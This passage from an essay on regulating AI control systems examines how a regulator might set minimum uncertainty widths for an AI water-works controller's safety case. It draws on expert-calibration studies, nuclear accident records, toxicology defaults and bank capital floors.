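A prescribed minimum would stop firms from losing business by being candid. When two firms offer equally safe controllers, the one that admits to an e of 0.001 loses the contract to the one that writes 0.00005. If both must meet the same minimum, neither gains by stating an e below it. A minimum also corrects developers who sincerely believe in their narrow sets, which no fine can do. And it is easy to enforce, because anyone who reads the application can see whether e is too small. The chance of catching a violation rises to nearly 1, whereas it was tiny when only an accident could expose one.

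A minimum width is hard to choose. The regulator needs evidence about how wrong stated ranges have been in the past, because an arbitrary minimum would only replace the developer's discretion with the regulator's.

### How far stated ranges fall short

Physicists have good records of their own errors, because they measure the same quantities again with better instruments. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked 306 estimates of particle properties. The true value fell outside the 98 per cent range 7 per cent of the time, rather than the expected 2 per cent. In seven smaller groups of estimates, this figure ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14.

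Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, used such records to derive a correction. He compared early measurements of 340 quantities in nuclear and particle physics with recent, much more precise ones. Between 15 and 30 per cent of the early values were wrong by more than two standard errors, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected if errors followed the normal bell curve. About 5 per cent were wrong by more than four standard errors, roughly 700 times as many as the bell curve predicts, even though he had excluded any value that was wrong by ten or more.

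Forecasts did worse in Shlyakhter's analysis of the United Nations' population projections for 1985 and the US government's energy projections for 1990. The energy forecasts made in 1987 were somewhat more accurate than those made in 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so surprises were about as common.

Shlyakhter's explanation is that people misjudge the standard error itself. The parameter u measures how badly they misjudge it. It is zero for the bell curve, about 1 for laboratory and environmental measurements, and about 3 for population and energy forecasts. When u is 1, a 95 per cent range has to extend 3.8 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, which makes it nearly twice as wide. When u is 3, Shlyakhter's approximate formula gives about 8.1 standard errors each way, which makes the range about four times as wide.

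Suppose the developer of the water-works controller puts the yearly probability of a release at 1 in a million and is 95 per cent sure that this is right to within a factor of ten. On a scale of factors, doubling the range means squaring the factor, so the correction has a large effect:

| Past record used | Range multiplied by | New factor | Top of the range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | May run |
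| Laboratory measurements | 1.9 | 87 | 1 in 11,500 | May run |
| Population and energy forecasts | 4.1 | 13,000 | 1 in 75 | May not run |

The answer depends on whether a model of a water works is more like a measurement of the electron's mass or a forecast of energy demand. It seems closer to the forecast, because it has to predict how people and machinery will behave. Shlyakhter recommends using the most similar record available but concedes that this record will usually be only partly relevant.

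A much larger study, Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016), supports the general approach. It analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Disagreements of five standard errors were up to 100,000 times more frequent than a normal distribution implies. Medical researchers were about as good as physicists at judging their own uncertainty. Bailey concludes that the effects of mistakes and unknown problems are "not completely unpredictable", which would need to be true for a regulator to set a sensible minimum width.

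### Experts and rival teams

Many figures in a safety case come from expert judgement. Roger Cooke and others have collected experts' ranges for quantities whose true values are now known. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 of the 90 per cent ranges and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. Lin and Wang (2009), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, measured how wide the ranges should have been, using 4,562 ranges from 203 experts on 27 panels. The subjects included crane failures, gas pipelines and office rents. On average, the ranges were 54 per cent of the necessary width. The best-calibrated panels gave ranges close to the necessary width, while those from a panel on the reliability of movable flood barriers were only about 15 per cent of it.

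Researchers disagree about the remedy. Lin and Bier's results support giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Lin and Wang doubt that this would achieve much, because on their measure experts differed less than questions did, and chance accounted for most of the variation. They suggest analysts may have to widen every expert's ranges.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports a very large gap between the best and worst experts on 33 later panels. Weighting the experts by performance beat a simple average on 26 of those panels when tested on held-back questions. But the paper's score rewards narrow ranges as well as accurate ones. The weighted ranges were about twice as informative as those from the simple average and somewhat less statistically accurate, so a regulator worried about narrow sets might still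 prefer the simple average.

*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people may choose a narrow range because a wide one gives the listener little information, and not because they are overconfident. This may well be true of some experts, but the regulator would still have to widen their ranges before relying on them.

Another way to measure the shortfall is to have several teams assess the same plant. In the European ASSURANCE project, between 1998 and 2001, seven teams each analysed the same ammonia storage facility, according to the final report from Risø, a Danish research laboratory. *Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* describes the aim as finding out how uncertainties affect a risk study's result and the decisions based on it. The teams gave widely different estimates of how often the same accidents would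 happen.

A regulator could commission several studies of a typical water works and reject any credal set narrower than the spread of their estimates. Even that spread would probably be too narrow, because teams that take their failure rates from the same handbooks will share the handbooks' errors.

### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

Nuclear power allows a more direct comparison of predictions with events. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. The suppliers of three designs for India had published accident rates of 1 to 7 per 10 million reactor-years. At those rates, the expected number of accidents worldwide by then would have been about 0.002 to 0.01.

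The comparison is a little unfair, because the accidents happened in older reactors and two of the three designs had not yet produced any power. To address this, Raju allowed for exponential improvements in safety and large differences between regions, and the conclusion still held. To rebut it, the suppliers would have to show that their designs are roughly 700 to 5,000 times safer than the reactors in the historical record.

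The gap is much smaller if the prediction is less extreme. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems (2012)* uses a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, which would imply about one accident so far, and compares that with the three to five that have occurred. The count depends on whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 are separate events. If they are one event, the total is three, and when one accident is expected, three or more would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

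*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that the industry's method dramatically underestimates risk. NRC analysts Siu, Stutzke and colleagues dispute such comparisons in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016). They cite worldwide estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 a year, while recent studies of 61 American reactors gave between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 10,000. They object that a worldwide average treats all reactors as interchangeable and ignores decades of improvements.

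This is a good objection, and the American record is compatible with the American studies. That record has one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the median of those studies, the chance of at least one accident would still be 17 per cent. But the record also fits a rate of 1 in 4,000, the top of the error band in the 1975 reactor study, at which we would expect almost exactly one accident. *WASH-1400 (1981)*, an early comparison with experience, concluded that the 1975 study's central estimate could not be too low, but one accident is too little evidence to settle that.

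The method may also be biased however accidents are counted. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that it underestimates risk because it can't account for dependence between the event that starts an accident and the systems that protect against it. Raju gives the example of Fukushima, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail was about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

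A regulator deriving a minimum width from this record would again have to choose a comparison. The American record gives a best estimate about six times the studies' median, while the worldwide record is hundreds or thousands of times the suppliers' predictions. The water-works controller can tolerate up to a hundredfold error in the odds, so it would pass with the first multiplier and fail with the second. Its p0 of 1 in a million looks more like a supplier's prediction than a study's median.

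### Three existing rules

Regulators of chemicals and banks have faced similar problems and set numbers anyway.

American toxicologists have used default uncertainty factors since the 1950s. They start with a dose that does no visible harm to animals, divide it by ten in case people are more sensitive than animals, and divide it by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. If 50 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight doesn't visibly harm rats, the acceptable dose for people is 0.5. The Environmental Protection Agency can divide by further factors of up to ten if, for example, the study was short or important tests are missing.

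Evidence can replace a default. Toxicologists often treat a factor of ten as two factors of about three, one for how the body processes a chemical and the other for how strongly the tissues react. Good data on the first can replace that factor and leave the second in place. For pesticides in food, a 1996 law adds another factor of ten to protect children, and the EPA may use a different factor only if reliable data show that it will be safe. Under the EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines, by contrast, analysts start with the available evidence and use a default where that evidence is insufficient.

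European bank supervisors require a bank that estimates its own risks to add a "margin of conservatism" to each estimate to allow for likely errors. Under guidelines from the European Banking Authority, this margin is the sum of three parts: one for faults in the bank's data and methods, one for changes (such as looser lending standards) that make its old data less relevant, and one for ordinary statistical error. The bank must also plan to correct the faults. But the bank calculates the margin itself, so if it doesn't notice a weakness, or doesn't admit to it, it adds nothing for it.

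The Basel output floor relies less on the bank's judgement. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it needs, once with its own models and once with a standard formula. The total it uses can't be below 72.5 per cent of the formula's result. If the formula gives £100 billion and the models give £50 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion. International regulators agreed on the floor in 2017, partly because model results varied so much between banks.

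The EU is phasing in the floor, which started at 50 per cent in 2025, rose to 55 per cent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. The UK has postponed its version more than once, and it is now due to start on 1 January 2027 and also reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. The US already has a different and stricter floor, because a 2010 law requires the largest banks to meet the standard requirement in full even if their models give a lower figure. It had not adopted the 72.5 per cent floor when its banking agencies proposed new capital rules on 19 March 2026. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the proposed package covers banks of all sizes.

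A floor of 72.5 per cent would be far too strict for the water works. If a standard formula gave an upper probability of 1 in 1,000, the developer's model could lower it only to about 1 in 1,380. The developer needs a tenfold reduction, and disputes about rare accidents often involve factors much larger than ten.

### When a minimum is a ban

If the regulator sets the minimum e at 0.001, even a perfect controller, with a p0 of zero, would fail. The upper probability of harm is never lower than e, so the controller's would be ten times the harm limit. If the regulator judged the present staff by the same rule, they would fail too, and the town would have no water.

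Any minimum above 0.0001 has this effect. A lower minimum, m, lets a controller pass if

p0 ≤ (0.0001 − m) / (1 − m)

p0 can be at most about 1 in 20,000 when m is 0.00005, and at most about 1 in 100,000 when m is 0.00009. So under contamination, a minimum width amounts to either a ban or a stricter limit on the reference model.

The regulator is unlikely to find evidence for a minimum low enough to avoid a ban, since that would take about 30,000 comparable models with no errors among them. It might reasonably conclude that nobody knows enough about AI controllers to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. But people are unlikely to notice a ban set through a technical parameter, so in that case the regulator should announce a ban and defend it. The public could then compare the risk of the controller with the risk of keeping the present staff.

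### Making the minimum passable

The regulator could set a minimum for each component instead of a single one for the whole model. Banks have such a rule under the latest Basel agreement, which doesn't let them put a company's yearly probability of default below 0.05 per cent. At the water works, the regulator could require developers to assume that the alarm fails at least 5 per cent of the time when the dosing control has failed. The controller would then pass if the dosing control failed no more than once in 500 years, which is a target engineers can work towards.

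The minimums have to be high enough to matter. The 0.05 per cent rule would hardly have affected the German banks' lowest estimates, which averaged 0.06 per cent and were still far too low. A developer can also add safeguards to its model until the product of the failure probabilities is small enough. Raju cites a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year, because three subsystems would each fail only once in a hundred years. If the second and third each had to have at least a 5 per cent chance of failing after the previous one, the result would be 1 in 40,000. Adding two more such safeguards to the model would lower it to 1 in 16 million. The regulator would therefore also need a minimum for the combined probability.

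Defaults that evidence can narrow, like those for chemicals, are more flexible. The regulator could start by assuming that the alarm always fails when the dosing control does. The upper probability would then be 1 in 1,000, so the developer would have to show that the alarm fails in at most one in ten dosing failures. To show this from statistics alone, the developer would need 29 dosing failures in which the alarm sounded every time, and 300 works would take almost a century to produce them. But the regulator could publish a schedule that lowers the assumed chance of alarm failure from 100 per cent to, say, 30 per cent if the alarm has its own battery, and to 5 per cent if it also has separate sensors and a different maintenance crew. The regulator would be using judgement to set these figures too, but it would set them before seeing which developers needed them.

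The regulator could also set the harm limit and the minimum width together. A limit of 1 in 10,000 may be sensible for a best estimate but impossible to meet for an upper probability that includes a prescribed allowance for ignorance. With a minimum e of 0.001, the limit might be 1 in 500. That would allow a controller with a p0 of nearly 1 in 1,000, so p0 should have its own limit, perhaps 1 in 100,000. The drawback is that the public would hear that the regulator tolerates a risk of 1 in 500, and the regulator would have to explain that half of this was an allowance for error. I think this is still better than a stricter limit that developers meet by understating e.

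Physical safeguards avoid the problem in a different way, because they limit the harm when the model is wrong. Suppose the works holds treated water in a tank until a simple chemical test, which the AI can't influence, shows that it is safe. If this stops at least 99 per cent of releases however the controller behaves, the worst case for h, the probability of a release when the model is wrong, falls from 1 to 0.01. With e at 0.001, the upper probability is

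0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = about 0.000011

This is about a ninth of the limit, and the controller would pass with any e up to about 1 in 100. The developer now has to defend the 99 per cent, which also depends on a model, but the model is of a tank and a test, and the regulator can check it by sending contaminated samples through. The safeguard has to be independent of whatever disables the controller, and the tank costs money. But of the four approaches, this is the only one that makes the water safer without relying on anyone to report their ignorance accurately.

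### Simple rules or accurate ones?

A uniform minimum will be wrong for most applicants. Doubling every range in Lin and Wang's data would have made the average width about right, but it would have left the flood-barrier panel's ranges at less than a third of the necessary width and made the best panels' ranges about twice as wide as necessary.

A multiplier is also easy to defeat. A developer who knows that the regulator will double its range can submit half the range. Shlyakhter wants analysts to find the range by a standard method before applying the correction, which helps if the regulator also prescribes the method. A developer can't defeat a fixed minimum for e this way, but it has a reason to understate p0 instead. With m at 0.00009, a developer whose honest estimate of p0 is 1 in 20,000 would need to report a fifth of that. Reviewers would have to examine the reference model as closely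 as they once examined e, but this would be easier because p0 depends on failure rates that engineers can partly measure.

The most serious objection to a fixed minimum is that it removes the reward for learning more about a model. If e can't go below 0.001, a developer gains nothing from ten years of careful tests on whether its model is right. Banks have the same problem once the output floor applies, since a better model can't reduce their required capital any further. A default that developers can narrow with evidence keeps the reward, but it also encourages them to publish only the studies that narrow the set.

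The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer make an argument for the other side, and Behn and colleagues apply it to banks. When cheating is hard to detect, a crude rule that regulators can enforce may work better than a precise one that they can't, though detailed rules would be better if regulators could see everything. Behn and colleagues note that many banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, too many for a supervisor to follow closely. Compliance was so expensive that only the largest banks adopted the new system, and they then increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. The crude rules had also distorted lending, by requiring the same capital for safe and risky loans in the same category, and Behn and colleagues don't claim to show which system was better overall.

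A regulator has most reason to prescribe a width for the parts of a credal set that it can't check. It can check ranges for hourly chlorine levels within weeks, so it has little reason to prescribe those. It can't check the chance that the alarm and the dosing control fail together, or the allowance for causes that nobody listed, and these two largely determine the verdict. It should prescribe a default width for the chance of joint failure, which engineering evidence can narrow, and a fixed minimum for the unlisted causes. The fixed minimum should come with either a harm limit that a well-built system can meet or a safeguard that makes the existing limit achievable.

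Developers would then lobby over the minimum, as banks have over the output floor. But they would have to lobby in public and before anyone had applied the minimum to their own systems, whereas a developer that sets its own e can choose it privately, knowing what verdict it will produce.
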